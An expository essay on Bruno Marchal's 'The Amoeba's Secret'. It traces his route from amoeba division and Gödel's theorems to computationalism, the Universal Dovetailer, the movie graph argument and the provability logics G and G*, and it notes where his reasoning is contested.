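# Bruno Marchal's "Le secret de l'amibe" and its English edition, "The Amoeba's Secret"

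## From the amoeba to Gödel's theorem, 1963 to 1977

*Le secret de l'amibe*, in English *The Amoeba's Secret*, is a short book by the Belgian mathematician Bruno Marchal. He finished it in May 2000, after his doctoral thesis had won a university research prize from the newspaper *Le Monde*. Its co-translator, Standish (2023), calls it a "semi-autobiography" in *Amoeba's Secret openly available under CC-BY license*. The ten chapters follow Marchal's life from a childhood fear of death, introducing each piece of his proof roughly when he came upon it. Two chapters, both titled "Darker Than You Think", concern his troubles with the university. Marchal concludes that if human beings are digital machines, then physics is not the fundamental science. Its laws would follow from the psychology of machines, meaning what machines can experience and what they can correctly assert about themselves.

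Marchal's argument assumes mechanism, which he also calls computationalism. Marchal (2023), in *The Amoeba's Secret*, introduces it through transplants. People survive with an artificial heart or kidney, and mechanism extends this to the whole body, including the brain, holding that a digital device that does the same job could replace any part if the copy is detailed enough. The substitution level is the degree of detail at which the person would survive, and Marchal sets no limit on how fine it may be. If the chemistry inside neurons matters to the mind, the copy must go down to molecules rather than stop at cells, but mechanism can still be true. An opponent would have to find something in the body that no digital copy reproduces at any level.

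Marchal assumes mechanism rather than defending it, and keeps his own opinion private. He asks readers who reject his conclusion either to reject an assumption or to find a mistake in the reasoning. He allows that a convinced materialist may read the whole work as a refutation of mechanism. That would be awkward for most materialists, who in his view accept mechanism themselves, often without noticing.

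### An amoeba that lives two days

Marchal was five or six when his father told him that fairies and angels did not exist. He minded mostly because they were immortal. Some time later he failed to get his dog to notice a tiny red mite, and he wondered whether angels might be too small for people to see. His father replied that people had looked for very small things with microscopes and had found many animals. He drew one of them, an amoeba, and explained that it divides in two at the end of its day instead of dying. Marchal asked whether amoebas were immortal and got no answer.

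In 1963, aged eight, Marchal gave a talk on microbes at his school in Brussels. His notes, preserved in an old notebook, contain the argument from which the rest of the book grows: an amoeba lives either one day or for ever, because if it lives two days it lives every day. (Real amoebas divide about every fifty hours; Marchal rounds this to a day.) The argument works by induction. To reach its second day, the amoeba must survive one division. The next division is no different, so if the amoeba survives the first it also survives the second, and so on without limit. It is "immortal" only in the sense that division never kills it; it can still be eaten. The conditional holds on any account of survival that treats all divisions alike and lets survival carry over from one to the next. The remaining question is whether an amoeba survives dividing once.

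Marchal first tried to settle whether an amoeba dies when it divides with what he called the Principle of the Inspector: no corpse, no murder. A dividing amoeba leaves no corpse, so nothing has died. He found the counterexample himself: a hydra that eats an amoeba kills it but digests it completely, so no corpse remains.

Marchal's second attempt went better. Watching a paramecium, another single-celled animal, through his microscope, he imagined being it and asked which of the two cells he would be after it divided. If both are the original, they should be the same animal, yet one can swim left while the other swims right. If only one is the original, nothing distinguishes it. Suppose he has survived as the left-hand cell. He cannot convince the right-hand cell of this, because it has the same memories and can offer the same evidence. Marchal felt that the amoeba did survive, and concluded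 that, if so, it could never prove this even to its twin, let alone to a human being. This is the secret of the title, and he took it to explain his father's silence, as well as the caption in a favourite children's book, which asked whether the paramecium is immortal but gave no answer.

As Marchal points out, the stalemate depends on the two daughters being exactly alike. Any difference might give one the better claim. The history is less certain than the argument, because the notebook entry, as he prints it, contains the conditional but nothing about twins who cannot convince each other. The only source for that part is his memory, which he wrote down some 37 years later and, as he says of another passage, in adult language.

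### Form or substance

From about 1968, Marchal read James Watson's *The Molecular Biology of the Gene* to find out whether an amoeba's daughters could be exactly alike, and it seemed that they could. A cell carries its description as a long word in a four-letter chemical alphabet, copies the word, and builds the new cell from it. The particular atoms that spell the word don't matter, and the cell constantly replaces them. Marchal inferred that an amoeba's identity lies in its form and activity, not in its substance, and that a faithful copy therefore preserves that identity. The French biologists François Jacob and Jacques Monod had shown how a bacterium switches genes on and off, and he later recognised in their work the "if, then, else" of a computer program.

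But Watson also wrote that cells obey the laws of chemistry, which were in another book, Linus Pauling's *General Chemistry*. Marchal could not decide which of the two to take on holiday. A text in four letters is finite, so it can be copied perfectly. Chemistry has discrete features, such as atoms and separate energy levels, but it rests on differential equations and real numbers. A real number can need infinitely many digits to specify, so it is not obvious that a finite process could copy it exactly. Quantum mechanics added to the problem, because the function describing even a single isolated particle reaches zero only at infinity. Perhaps, he thought, some thread always joined the two amoebas, and there had only ever been one, which appeared to divide.

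### If DA gives AA

On a school trip to London in 1971, Marchal picked up a little red book in Foyles, *Gödel's Proof*, a popular account by Ernest Nagel and James R. Newman of what the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. Marchal had never heard of Gödel, but the code in the proof caught his eye. Gödel had found a way for formulas to describe other formulas, much as DNA describes a cell, and with it a general recipe for building a formula that refers to itself. Marchal saw in this something that reproduced without any underlying chemistry, and so without real numbers to worry about, and he called it an abstract amoeba.

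The riddle that opens Marchal's third chapter captures the recipe: if DA gives AA, DB gives BB and DC gives CC, what does DD give? D is an instruction to write two copies of whatever follows, so DD gives DD. It reproduces itself, although D was built only to duplicate other things. Elsewhere Marchal writes the rule as Dx = "xx". The quotation marks show that the output is a text, a description of the next generation. Without them, a computer would immediately run the new DD, get DD again, and never finish.

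Logicians call the method diagonalisation. In a table with a row and a column for every expression, each cell holds the result of applying the row's expression to the column's, and the cells where an expression is applied to itself run down the diagonal. Self-reference in programs began with the logician Stephen Kleene, according to the University of Delaware's *Machine Self-Reference*. Marchal later obtained Kleene's 1952 textbook, by then out of print, from the national library.

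One change makes the trick far more powerful. Let D applied to X do something *to* XX instead of just writing it. Then DD does that same thing to DD, that is, to itself. Marchal uses this to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt or run for ever. Suppose there were such a program, and call it STOP?. Then one could write a D with this behaviour:

- D applied to X: if STOP? reports that XX halts, loop for ever; otherwise halt.

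Now put D in the place of X:

- D applied to D: if STOP? reports that DD halts, loop for ever; otherwise halt.

DD loops if STOP? reports that it halts, and halts if STOP? reports that it loops. STOP? is wrong either way, so it cannot exist. The proof rules out only a method that is right about all programs; many individual programs are still easy to judge. Marchal admits that he did not see all this on first reading. In 1971 the word "computer" made him think of refrigerator-sized cabinets in banks.

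Gödel's own results concern formal systems. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules for which a mechanical procedure can check whether something is a proof. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the two theorems roughly as follows.

1. Any consistent formal system that contains a certain amount of arithmetic leaves some arithmetical statement neither proved nor disproved.
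2. No such system can prove its own consistency.

The first theorem uses the same diagonal, with "is not provable" in place of the halting test. This gives a sentence G for which the system can prove that G holds exactly when G is not provable. If the system proved G, it could also check that proof and establish that G is provable, which amounts to not-G, so the system would be inconsistent. A consistent system therefore does not prove G, and G is true. (Showing that it does not prove not-G either requires a slightly stronger assumption, or a modified sentence that J. Barkley Rosser found in 1936.) The second theorem comes from carrying out this reasoning inside the system, which can thus prove "if this system is consistent, then G". If it could also prove its own consistency, it could prove G, which a consistent system cannot do.

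### "I survived" and "I am consistent"

Marchal read Gödel's second theorem as a result about honesty. In his reading, an entity that states only truths therefore cannot state that it does so, and any entity that vouches for its own honesty is dishonest. He had already encountered this idea while observing amoebas under the microscope. He drew an analogy between "I survived" and "I am consistent", and grouped "I am conscious" with them.

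This reading slightly overstates the system's honesty. In a footnote, Marchal defines a consistent system as one that does not prove false propositions, "or contradictory propositions", but these are different conditions. Proving nothing false is soundness, which is stronger than consistency, because a system can be free of contradiction and still prove falsehoods. For example, by Gödel's second theorem, ordinary arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Adding the axiom "arithmetic is inconsistent" therefore creates no contradiction, and the enlarged system is consistent even though its new axiom is false.

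The slip affects his sketch of Gödel's proof, where he argues that if G were false the system would prove a falsehood "and thus be inconsistent". That does not follow as stated, but the checking step given above fills the gap, so the theorem still holds. The gloss about honesty is harder to defend. The system cannot prove that it never contradicts itself. The claim that it never proves anything false is stronger, and by Alfred Tarski's theorem, which Marchal explains in the same chapter, a sound system of this kind cannot even define truth for all its own sentences.

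Even if "honest" means only "free of contradiction", the amoeba and the formal system are still alike in that something is supposed to be true of each that it cannot prove. Marchal openly connects the two cases by modelling the communication of a truth as a formal proof. But the reasons for the failure differ. The amoeba fails because its twin has an equal claim, so the difficulty would disappear without the twin. A formal system fails because a proof of its consistency would give it a proof of G, and with that a contradiction.

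The two cases also differ for an outside observer. A formal system's consistency is unprovable only from within, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that for many theories a conclusive argument from outside is possible. Someone watching an amoeba divide could record every molecule and still not know whether it survived. It is unclear whether there is a fact to know, whereas a system either contains a contradiction or does not. The analogy therefore compares a theorem with an intuition about what it is to remain the same individual. The theorem shows that a system may be unable to prove a truth about itself, but it does not support the belief that the amoeba survives. Marchal continued to doubt the connection into the 1980s.

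In 1971, though, it decided his career, and he chose to study mathematics rather than biology or chemistry. He quarrelled with his friend Dominique, who held that physics was the fundamental science. Marchal replied that one learns more from understanding how a brain looking at the universe arrives at a theory of it than from the theory itself, and that if brains are like formal systems, what they are made of does not matter. Watson held that the cell obeys the laws of chemistry, but Marchal had a hunch, which he had not yet derived, that chemistry might obey the laws of the cell.

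When Standish (2014), in *Amoeba's Secret, by Bruno Marchal available from Kindle store*, announced the translation to two online discussion groups, a member named Bill Taylor replied that Marchal had been unlucky to find Nagel and Newman's little red book, which he called "horribly out of date, misleading, crucially imprecise". Marchal insisted that he had been lucky, since he had found the Dx = "xx" method there. He wrote that some lack of rigour was normal in a short popular introduction, and that the book's one real error was its conclusion against mechanism, which had at least made him think.

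Taylor gave no details, but the philosopher Hilary Putnam had made a similar complaint earlier. Nagel and Newman (1961), in *Putnam's Review of Gödel's Proof*, quote and dispute his charge that their central chapter ends in "an extremely serious misstatement" and never proves that G is unprovable. Marchal took the construction of self-reference from the book, which was not what Putnam was attacking, and soon moved on to Kleene and to the Belgian philosopher Jean Ladrière's long study of the limits of formal systems.

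By Marchal's account, a logic professor at the Université Libre de Bruxelles, whom he calls X, told him to forget Gödel's theorem and spent Marchal's final year persuading him that he was an idiot. He says he gave up logic in 1977 and became a schoolteacher.

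## The argument from copying people to the origin of physics, 1980 to 1988

After giving up logic, Marchal was free to return to chemistry, which led him to quantum mechanics. In *Dear Freedom*, the book's fifth chapter, he describes the next ten years as a detour that brought him back to his childhood ideas. During those years he replaced the amoeba with a human traveller and found a physical theory in which observers divide.

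### Teleporters and dividing observers

Quantum mechanics describes an unobserved particle as a wave that evolves deterministically according to Schrödinger's equation. An observer who looks for the particle finds it in one place, and the theory gives only the probability of each place. Physicists disagree about what happens when someone looks. John von Neumann and Eugene Wigner held that the observer's consciousness collapses the wave to a single result. In 1957 Hugh Everett argued that the wave never collapses. He treated the observer as a machine with a memory and applied the same equation to it. If an electron can pass through either of two holes, the combined wave of electron and observer comes to describe one observer who remembers seeing the electron at the left hole and another who remembers seeing it at the right. The result seems random to each of them, although the equation is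 deterministic.

Marchal wavered between Wigner and Everett, and in his 1980 diary he described two "realisations". The minor one was that anyone willing to travel by a machine that scans the body, destroys it and rebuilds it elsewhere has accepted that his identity does not lie in the matter of his body. He spent a year trying this argument on friends at the Café Beppino, which sometimes annoyed them. He wrote the major realisation as "WIGNER = EVERETT" and thought it impossible to communicate. He later called it a lure his own mind had created to make him believe in matter.

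In 1984 Marchal found what he called the movie graph paradox. A second paradox, which he cannot date, concerned a program that runs all programs. He still believed in matter, so he took both as serious difficulties for mechanism. His 1986 diary records how he changed his mind. The solutions of Schrödinger's equation are computable, so a program that generates every computation also generates Everett's many histories as a special case. The paradoxes were no stranger than quantum mechanics, and strange in a similar way. He now read them as an argument for the reversal, in which physics follows from the psychology of machines. The resemblance to quantum mechanics weakens the objection that mechanism has absurd consequences, but it gives no independent reason to think mechanism true.

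Marchal presented the argument publicly in 1987 and published it in Toulouse in 1988, as he recalled in the discussion after Standish announced the translation. The book follows a later version, which he presented at a congress in Dubrovnik in April 2000.

### Church's thesis

Marchal understood the importance of the universal machine, which can imitate every other digital machine, when a friend showed him his new home computer, a TRS 80, in the early 1980s. Its universality depends on Church's thesis, the claim that a universal machine can compute whatever any definite procedure can compute. If the thesis is true, all general-purpose computers and programming languages are equivalent except in speed.

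The American logician Alonzo Church had proposed to define "computable" as whatever he could express in a notation of his own, the lambda calculus. Kleene did not believe that any single notation could be enough, and he tried to refute Church by diagonalisation. Formulas are finite strings, so one can arrange them by length and then alphabetically, which gives a list of functions f₀, f₁, f₂ and so on. Kleene then defined a new function:

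g(n) = fₙ(n) + 1

To compute g(n), we find the nth function in the list, apply it to n and add 1. If Church was right, g must be in the list, say at position k. Then g(k) = fₖ(k), but by definition g(k) = fₖ(k) + 1. So g(k) = g(k) + 1, and 0 = 1.

Church's notation can express g, although it seems to have missed this computable function. The contradiction arises only if g(k) is a number. A machine computing g(k) looks up the kth function, which is g itself, so it starts computing g(k) again and never produces a value. The list has to include functions that give no answer for some inputs, and the diagonal method then no longer produces a function missing from the list.

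In *The Origin of Physical Laws and Sensations*, Marchal (2004) shows why nobody can remove these functions. He supposes a language, T-Fortran, whose programs always finish and which can express every function that always gives an answer. The g defined for T-Fortran would also always give an answer, and this time Kleene's contradiction would follow. T-Fortran therefore cannot exist, and neither can a general test that picks out the programs that always finish.

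Kleene's failure shows that computability does not have a problem that affects provability, where the diagonal argument always produces a truth that the system cannot prove. Gödel called this exception "a kind of miracle" in a 1946 lecture that Marchal quotes. Kleene's failure does not prove Church's thesis, which equates an informal idea with a formal one.

### A program that runs every program

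Marchal's Universal Dovetailer generates all programs and runs them all. It cannot finish one before starting the next, because some never finish and no test can remove them in advance, so it runs a little of each in turn. In one simple schedule, round k runs one more step of each of programs 1 to k:

| Round | Program 1 | Program 2 | Program 3 | Program 4 | Total steps so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
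| 1 | step 1 | | | | 1 |
| 2 | step 2 | step 1 | | | 3 |
| 3 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | | 6 |
| 4 | step 4 | step 3 | step 2 | step 1 | 10 |

Program 3 makes its fifth step in round 7, and by the end of that round the Dovetailer has made 28 steps in all. It eventually makes every step of every program. The Dovetailer is a short program that an ordinary computer could start today, although it would never finish. Marchal compares it to Borges's Library of Babel, which contains every possible book. If mechanism is true, the Dovetailer also generates every possible reader and every dream those readers might have.

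### What the argument assumes

Marchal's hypothesis has three parts:

- **The mechanist bet.** There is a substitution level at which I would survive.
- **Church's thesis.** All universal machines can imitate one another exactly.
- **Arithmetical realism.** The statements of arithmetic are true or false independently of me.

Marchal calls the first a bet because nobody can be certain which level is right. Audiences often object that someone who received another person's brain would not survive, since the donor would wake up in the recipient's body. Marchal agrees, and says the substitution was made at the wrong level. Replacing chapter 4 of Proust with chapter 4 of *Alice in Wonderland* spoils the book, but replacing each letter with the same letter changes nothing.

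Some philosophers doubt that brains compute. *Author's Reply to Corey Maley*, a post defending the book *The Idealized Mind*, argues that computational models of the brain give no evidence that nervous systems literally compute. Mechanism could be true even if brains don't compute, because it requires only that a computing replacement would preserve the person.

Marchal also temporarily assumes that there is an ordinary concrete universe, that the operators have guessed the right level, and that computers far enough apart do not affect one another.

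### Washington or Moscow

A traveller enters a booth in Brussels. While he is under anaesthesia, the booth scans and destroys his body and sends the data to Marseille, where another booth rebuilds him. By hypothesis he survives, because this is only a transplant of the whole body at the right level.

If the machine in Marseille stores the data for a year before rebuilding the traveller, an outside observer records the delay. The traveller carries a notebook, which is copied along with him. Because the booth has no window or clock, he writes what he would have written without the delay, "It worked, and I am in Marseille." Marchal uses this difference to define the third-person account as the outside observer's record and the first-person account as what the traveller writes in his notebook.

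Next, booths in Washington and Moscow both rebuild a traveller scanned in Paris. The observer records him in both cities. One copy writes "Washington" in his notebook, the other writes "Moscow", and neither writes "Washington and Moscow". Before the scan, the traveller cannot be certain which city he will feel himself to be in, even though he knows everything about the procedure. Marchal calls this first-person indeterminacy.

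In his 2004 paper, Marchal gives each city a probability of ½ because the two outcomes are symmetrical, and adds that repeating the experiment would also support this figure. To take an example that is not his, if every copy goes through ten duplications, the result is 1,024 notebooks. One contains "Washington" ten times, 252 contain it exactly five times, and 672 contain it between four and six times. Most of the owners would think they had been tossing a fair coin, though no step of the procedure is random. But the example cannot justify the probability of ½, because treating all the notebooks as equally likely already assumes it.

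John Clark, a long-standing critic on the Everything List, an online discussion group, rejects this step. In the thread *Sean Carroll gets past "Step 3" of the UDA* (Resch, 2019), Jason Resch quoted the physicist Sean Carroll as saying that, on Everett's account, someone who knew the whole wave still could not predict what would happen to him personally. Resch thought the same was true of Marchal's duplication. Clark replied that after one of Everett's splits it is obvious whom yesterday's question addressed and what the right answer would have been. He argued that neither is obvious after a duplication, because "you" no longer refers to one person, so Marchal has not asked a question.

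Marchal answers that a prediction about future experience, written in the traveller's notebook, counts as correct only if every copy confirms it. If both booths serve coffee, the traveller can safely write "I will drink coffee" and "I will see only one city", because both copies will confirm these predictions. If he writes "I will see Washington", the copy in Moscow will find that he was wrong.

This shows that no prediction naming one city can be right for both copies. But Clark can accept that and still deny that the traveller is ignorant of anything, because the traveller can predict everything both notebooks will say. The rest of the argument requires the traveller to weigh his possible futures as he would the outcomes of a lottery. Resch fairly asks why dividing a universe should produce apparent chance when dividing a person does not. One difference is that Everett's wave comes with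 numbers from which physicists calculate the odds, whereas the only basis for odds in a duplication is its symmetry.

### Copies that come late, or live in a simulation

If a traveller cannot notice a delay, delaying his reconstruction in Moscow alone should not change how likely he thinks he is to find himself in each city. Marchal applies this to a machine that scans someone in Brussels and builds a copy in Lille without destroying the original. He argues that staying in Brussels is equivalent to being destroyed and rebuilt there without delay. The traveller should therefore expect to find himself in Brussels or Lille just as he would expect Washington or Moscow.

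Marchal admits in the 2004 paper that this is counterintuitive, since the machine in Brussels only takes a very detailed picture. One might accept a copy as oneself when the original is gone, yet insist that the original takes precedence while it exists. His assumption about distant computers partly answers this objection. If the traveller survives in Lille when the Brussels booth destroys him, what happens in Brussels cannot undo that survival. But surviving in Lille doesn't by itself settle how strongly he should expect to find himself there.

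The last variation replaces Washington and Moscow with simulations. Marchal adapts the old argument that a dreamer cannot tell he is dreaming. The traveller would mistake a sufficiently detailed simulation for the real city for at least a limited time, and for longer if the simulation were more detailed.

Marchal combines these results in what he calls the general invariance lemma. Under this lemma, the way a person weighs the outcomes of being copied does not depend on where or when the copies appear, or on whether their surroundings are real or virtual. A distant copy can therefore change what someone here should expect, even though nothing physical passes between the two places. Marchal sees this as a first-person counterpart to the non-locality of quantum mechanics.

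### The pencil and the flying pig

Marchal now supposes that somewhere in the universe a real computer runs the Universal Dovetailer, and that the universe lasts long enough for it to run for ever. Someone about to drop a pencil ordinarily expects it to fall because pencils always have, or because of gravity. But if mechanism is true, his present state is a state of some computation, and the Dovetailer will reach that state infinitely often and continue it in every way a program can. He is in the position of the traveller in Brussels, but with infinitely many copies elsewhere. By the invariance lemma, it doesn't matter that the copies are virtual or that most of them appear very late.

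To predict what he will see, he has to weigh all these continuations, including some in which the pencil falls and others in which it rises and turns into a flying pig. Gravity has to follow from whatever makes continuations like the pig rare, and can no longer be a basic fact that excludes them. Marchal concludes that physics, in this sense, reduces to a search for a measure, a rule that assigns weights to computational histories. The conclusion holds at any substitution level. In the 2004 paper, the "brain" that needs copying can be as large as the Milky Way.

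Marchal also needs to explain why people agree about what they see. If a machine duplicates a whole population, everyone in the same copy sees the same outcome and can settle bets on it. The indeterminacy then looks like a public fact, as it does in physics.

A materialist can avoid the argument's conclusion by denying that the universe is big enough. Standish (2016) notes in *The Movie Graph Argument Revisited* that a universe might run down before the Dovetailer reached any conscious program. He adds that a universe without infinite time is still large enough if it can run the programs for all the experiences possible in a human lifetime. Marchal calls the small-universe objection ad hoc but accepts that it is logically possible.

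### Removing the universe

The book offers two arguments against this escape. One uses Occam's razor, the rule against assuming more than an explanation needs. If the laws of physics followed from the computations alone, there would be no reason to also assume a concrete universe or a real Dovetailer. Marchal states this as a conditional, and nobody has yet derived the laws of physics from the computations.

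The movie graph argument avoids that condition. Standish describes a conscious computation running on a network of light-sensitive elements set in a glass plate, while a camera films it. Someone then cuts connections in the network and projects the film onto the plate, so that each element lights up as before. If physical activity produces the experience, the experience must still be there. But the plate now contributes nothing, so one can remove it, and then switch off the projector's light, which also contributes nothing. That leaves a moving strip of film, and since motion is relative, an observer walking past a stationary strip would be equivalent. Whether the film is conscious would then depend on whether someone walks past it. Marchal concludes that experience belongs to the computation and not to the matter that carries it out.

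The American philosopher Maudlin (1989) independently published a similar argument in *Computation and Consciousness* but drew the opposite conclusion. His machine Klara computes, while Olympia only replays the states Klara went through. To answer the objection that Olympia would go wrong if anything changed, he attached a spare Klara at each step, ready to take over. Nothing changes in the actual run, so the spares never move. It would be odd if connecting idle machinery could switch consciousness on. Maudlin kept matter and gave up computationalism, while Marchal did the reverse, and the argument alone does not show which of them is right.

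Several replies defend computationalism against Maudlin. Hardcastle's *Conscious Computations* argues that he confuses an algorithm with the actual computation. According to *The Causal History of Computational Activity* (1991), the input to a real computation must actively cause what follows, and in Olympia it does not. Colin Klein's *Olympia and Other O-Machines* (2015) groups Olympia with Turing's oracle machines, which can consult answers they have not computed, and concludes that Olympia shows nothing about ordinary computers. A materialist can use such replies against Marchal too. The film and the original network differ physically in what causes each element to light up, so matter may still determine which of them is conscious.

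The dispute is over whether idle parts matter. In a July 1999 exchange, Maloney argued in *Re: Implementation* that they do, because they change which program a machine is running. Marchal asked how a block that does nothing during a run could be necessary for an experience during that run. This is a good question, but a simple case favours Maloney. An "and" element and an "or" element give the same output whenever their two inputs agree, so a record of a run in which the inputs always agreed cannot show which one the machine contained. If experience depends on the computation, it may well depend on what the parts would have done with other inputs. *The projective wave theory of consciousness* likewise argues that the physical events in a computer do not determine what it computes, and, like Maudlin, rejects computational theories of consciousness in the brain.

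Standish adds that if Everett is right, the spare Klaras are not idle, because what they would have done actually happens in other branches. This defends matter against the movie graph argument but not against the pencil argument, because he thinks a universe with so many branches is big enough for the earlier steps to apply.

The movie graph argument therefore works better against materialists who hold that only the activity during a run matters than against those who also count causes and unused capacities. Marchal writes in the book that he is no longer satisfied with his presentation of the argument and finds Maudlin's better in some respects.

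Without a physical computer, the computations have to take place in arithmetic. If a given program reaches a given state after a million steps, that is an arithmetical fact, and under arithmetical realism it is true whether or not anyone runs the program. In Resch's thread, Clark objects that such computations do nothing and that a real computation needs matter and electricity. Resch asks why a computation's states should have to come and go when each could exist timelessly.

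Marchal defends realism by recalling that the Pythagoreans hid the proof that the square root of 2 is irrational, which he thinks would make no sense if mathematics were mere convention. But people can also dislike what follows from their own conventions. In any case, Clark could accept that the arithmetical statements are true and still deny that their truth is enough for anyone to feel pain. Marchal's realism concerns only truth, so the movie graph argument has to establish that this truth is enough.

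### The missing measure

Even if every step holds, the argument doesn't explain why pencils fall. Marchal claims that these steps show that physics must reduce to psychology, but not that they show how. When Resch wrote in his thread that one could derive the appearance of a physical universe from arithmetic, Brent Meeker replied that so far this was "hand waving aspiration".

Counting continuations does not work, because there are infinitely many with flying pigs and infinitely many without. Standish proposes weighting programs by length, so that each extra binary digit halves a program's weight. This would favour orderly worlds if short programs produce them and flying pigs need additional instructions. Markus Müller's *Law without law* (2020) also starts from the observer's state instead of the world, and uses universal induction, a general method of predicting the next item in a sequence,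 to set the probabilities of what the observer sees next. But Müller adopts this rule as a postulate. Marchal claims that mechanism already determines these probabilities, so he cannot do the same without adding to his three hypotheses.

Marchal cannot use Everett's probabilities, because if his argument is right, the measure also has to explain the quantum wave. He finds it encouraging that indeterminacy and a form of non-locality appear even though the argument assumes no quantum physics. These resemblances are only general, though, and do not give the probability of any measurement outcome. In the 2004 paper, Marchal accepts that the programme may fail. He writes that a clear contradiction would refute mechanism, but strange consequences alone would not count against it.

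## What a machine can prove about itself, 1987 to 1998

The copying argument relies on everyday notions, such as what a traveller expects, which are too imprecise to show how physics could come from the psychology of machines. In the eighth chapter, *The Machine and its Guardian Angel*, Marchal replaces them with formal logic. He takes a machine that proves theorems, works out what it can prove about itself, and looks for the general form of physical laws in the result.

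He developed much of this at IRIDIA, an artificial intelligence institute at the Université Libre de Bruxelles. Its founder, Philippe Smets, needed someone who knew modal logic, which adds symbols for notions such as "necessarily" and "possibly" to ordinary logic. Marchal started there in January 1987 and taught the subject while writing his Brussels thesis. Marchal (2004), in *Conscience et Mecanisme*, describes the later Lille thesis as a concise presentation of the last two sections of the Brussels one. The Lille thesis could be shorter because he simply defined machine psychology as what a correct machine proves about itself, a step the Brussels thesis explains over seven sections.

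The machine is a program that proves theorems of arithmetic, including theorems about its own proofs, which Gödel's coding turns into statements about numbers. Marchal assumes that it is sound, so everything it proves is true. He uses these symbols:

- **□p**: the machine proves p.
- **◇p**: p is consistent for the machine, meaning that it does not prove not-p.
- **⊤** and **⊥**: a trivial truth, such as 0 = 0, and a falsehood, such as 0 = 1.

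"The machine is consistent" is then ◇⊤, which amounts to saying that it does not prove ⊥.

### A proof that Santa Claus exists

Marchal introduces his main tool, Löb's theorem, through a paradox. Let P be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then Santa Claus exists."

1. Suppose that P is true. Then if P is true, Santa Claus exists, because that is what P states. We have supposed that P is true, so he exists.
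2. We have now shown that if P is true, Santa Claus exists. But that is P itself, so P is true, and we no longer need to suppose it.
3. Since P is true, Santa Claus exists.

The machine cannot formulate P because, by Tarski's theorem, it cannot define truth for its own sentences. Many people blame self-reference, but diagonalisation produces self-referring sentences in arithmetic too.

The machine can define provability, however, and the logician M. H. Löb put "provable" in place of "true". Let S be any sentence, let □P mean "the machine proves P", and let P now be equivalent to □P → S. If the machine proves P, it can check that proof and so also prove □P. From P and □P it gets S. The machine can carry out this reasoning itself, so it proves □P → □S. Now suppose it can also prove □S → S. Then it proves □P → S, which is equivalent to P. It therefore proves P, then □P, and from these S.

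By Löb's theorem, if the machine proves □S → S, it also proves S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic*, Löb was answering a question Leon Henkin posed in 1952 about sentences that assert their own provability. Such a sentence is equivalent to its own provability, so the machine proves □S → S and therefore S. Henkin's sentence is thus both true and provable, unlike Gödel's.

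Gödel's second theorem follows if we put ⊥ for S. The statement □⊥ → ⊥ means that the machine does not prove ⊥, that is, that it is consistent. If the machine proved this statement, then by Löb's theorem it would also prove ⊥. A consistent machine therefore cannot prove that it is consistent.

In general, the machine can prove "if I prove S, then S is true" only when it already proves S. In his 2004 paper, Marchal calls such a machine modest, a word he credits to Rohit Parikh.

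### The guardian angel

In 1976 Robert Solovay showed that a short list of axioms captures everything the machine can prove about its own provability in this notation. Marchal calls the resulting logic G. To ordinary propositional logic it adds:

- **K:** □(A → B) → (□A → □B). If the machine proves that A implies B, and proves A, it proves B.
- **4:** □A → □□A. If it proves A, it proves that it proves A.
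- **L:** □(□A → A) → □A. This is Löb's theorem, stated about the machine.

There are two rules. Modus ponens takes us from A and A → B to B, and necessitation takes us from A to □A. (Axiom 4 is redundant, since it follows from the rest.)

Solovay also found the logic of what is true about the machine, whether or not the machine can prove it. This logic, G*, contains all the theorems of G and adds □A → A, which holds because the machine is sound. It keeps modus ponens but drops necessitation. If it kept the rule, it could go from □⊥ → ⊥ to □(□⊥ → ⊥), then by L to □⊥, and finally to ⊥. (The book starts G* from only the axioms of G, which is too little once necessitation is gone, since even □⊤ would be missing. The 2004 paper correctly starts from all the theorems.)

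Marchal calls G* the machine's guardian angel because it contains truths about the machine that the machine cannot prove. These include ◇⊤, which means that the machine is consistent, and ◇□⊥, which means that it cannot rule out being inconsistent. He identifies the amoeba's secret with the formulas that belong to G* but not to G. G* is justified only by the assumption that the machine is sound, so applying it to an unsound machine would lead to false conclusions.

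A program can decide whether any given formula belongs to G or G*, and Marchal wrote provers for both in the programming language Lisp. No program can decide the truth of arithmetical statements in general, and G and G* are decidable only because their notation is so limited. If one adds phrases such as "for every number", no reasonable set of axioms can capture the laws of provability, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

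### Proof and knowledge

Marchal needs a first-person point of view, but G describes the machine only from outside. When the machine proves something about its own proofs, it reasons about a coded description of itself, as the traveller might reason about the scan of his body. Marchal takes the first person to be the one who knows, and knowledge has to be true. Provability does not behave like knowledge for the machine, because by Löb's theorem it cannot prove in general that if p is provable, then p is true (□p → p).

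Marchal takes his definition of knowledge from Plato's *Theaetetus*, which considers the proposal that knowledge is true opinion with a justification. The machine knows p if it proves p and p is true. It cannot define "p is true", but it can assert p, so Marchal writes "□p and p". For example, the machine can state "I prove that 7 is prime, and 7 is prime". It can do this for any particular sentence, but no single formula in its language covers them all.

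Knowledge in this sense obeys the usual laws:

- Whatever the machine knows is true, and the machine can prove this, because p is part of "□p and p".
- If the machine proves p, it can also prove □p, and therefore that it knows p.
- If it knows p, it knows that it knows p, by axiom 4.

Together with K, these laws make up S4, a standard logic of knowledge. Löb's theorem adds another law, found by the Polish logician Andrzej Grzegorczyk: □(□(A → □A) → A) → A, where the box now means knowledge. In the late 1970s George Boolos, Robert Goldblatt, and A. V. Kuznetsov and A. Y. Muravitsky independently proved that the resulting logic, S4Grz, is complete. Grzegorczyk's law fits states of knowledge that develop without returning to an earlier one, and Marchal reads it as a logic of subjective time. The angel has nothing to add here, because the machine can prove every true law of this kind.

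Marchal argues that nobody could have a formula for their own knowledge, so the machine's lack of one neither separates it from people nor shows that it knows nothing. Suppose a reasoner could define "I know x", could prove that whatever it knows is true, and knew everything it proved. Diagonalisation would then give a sentence k equivalent to "I do not know k". If the reasoner knew k, then k would be true, and so it would not know k. The reasoner has now proved that it does not know k, which is equivalent to k. It therefore knows k, which is a contradiction.

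This proof doesn't require the reasoner to be a machine, so Marchal's reply works. A reasoner can also know something without being able to define knowledge. But the proof doesn't show that "□p and p" matches what people mean by knowledge, and Marchal admits he is less sure of his definitions than of the copying argument.

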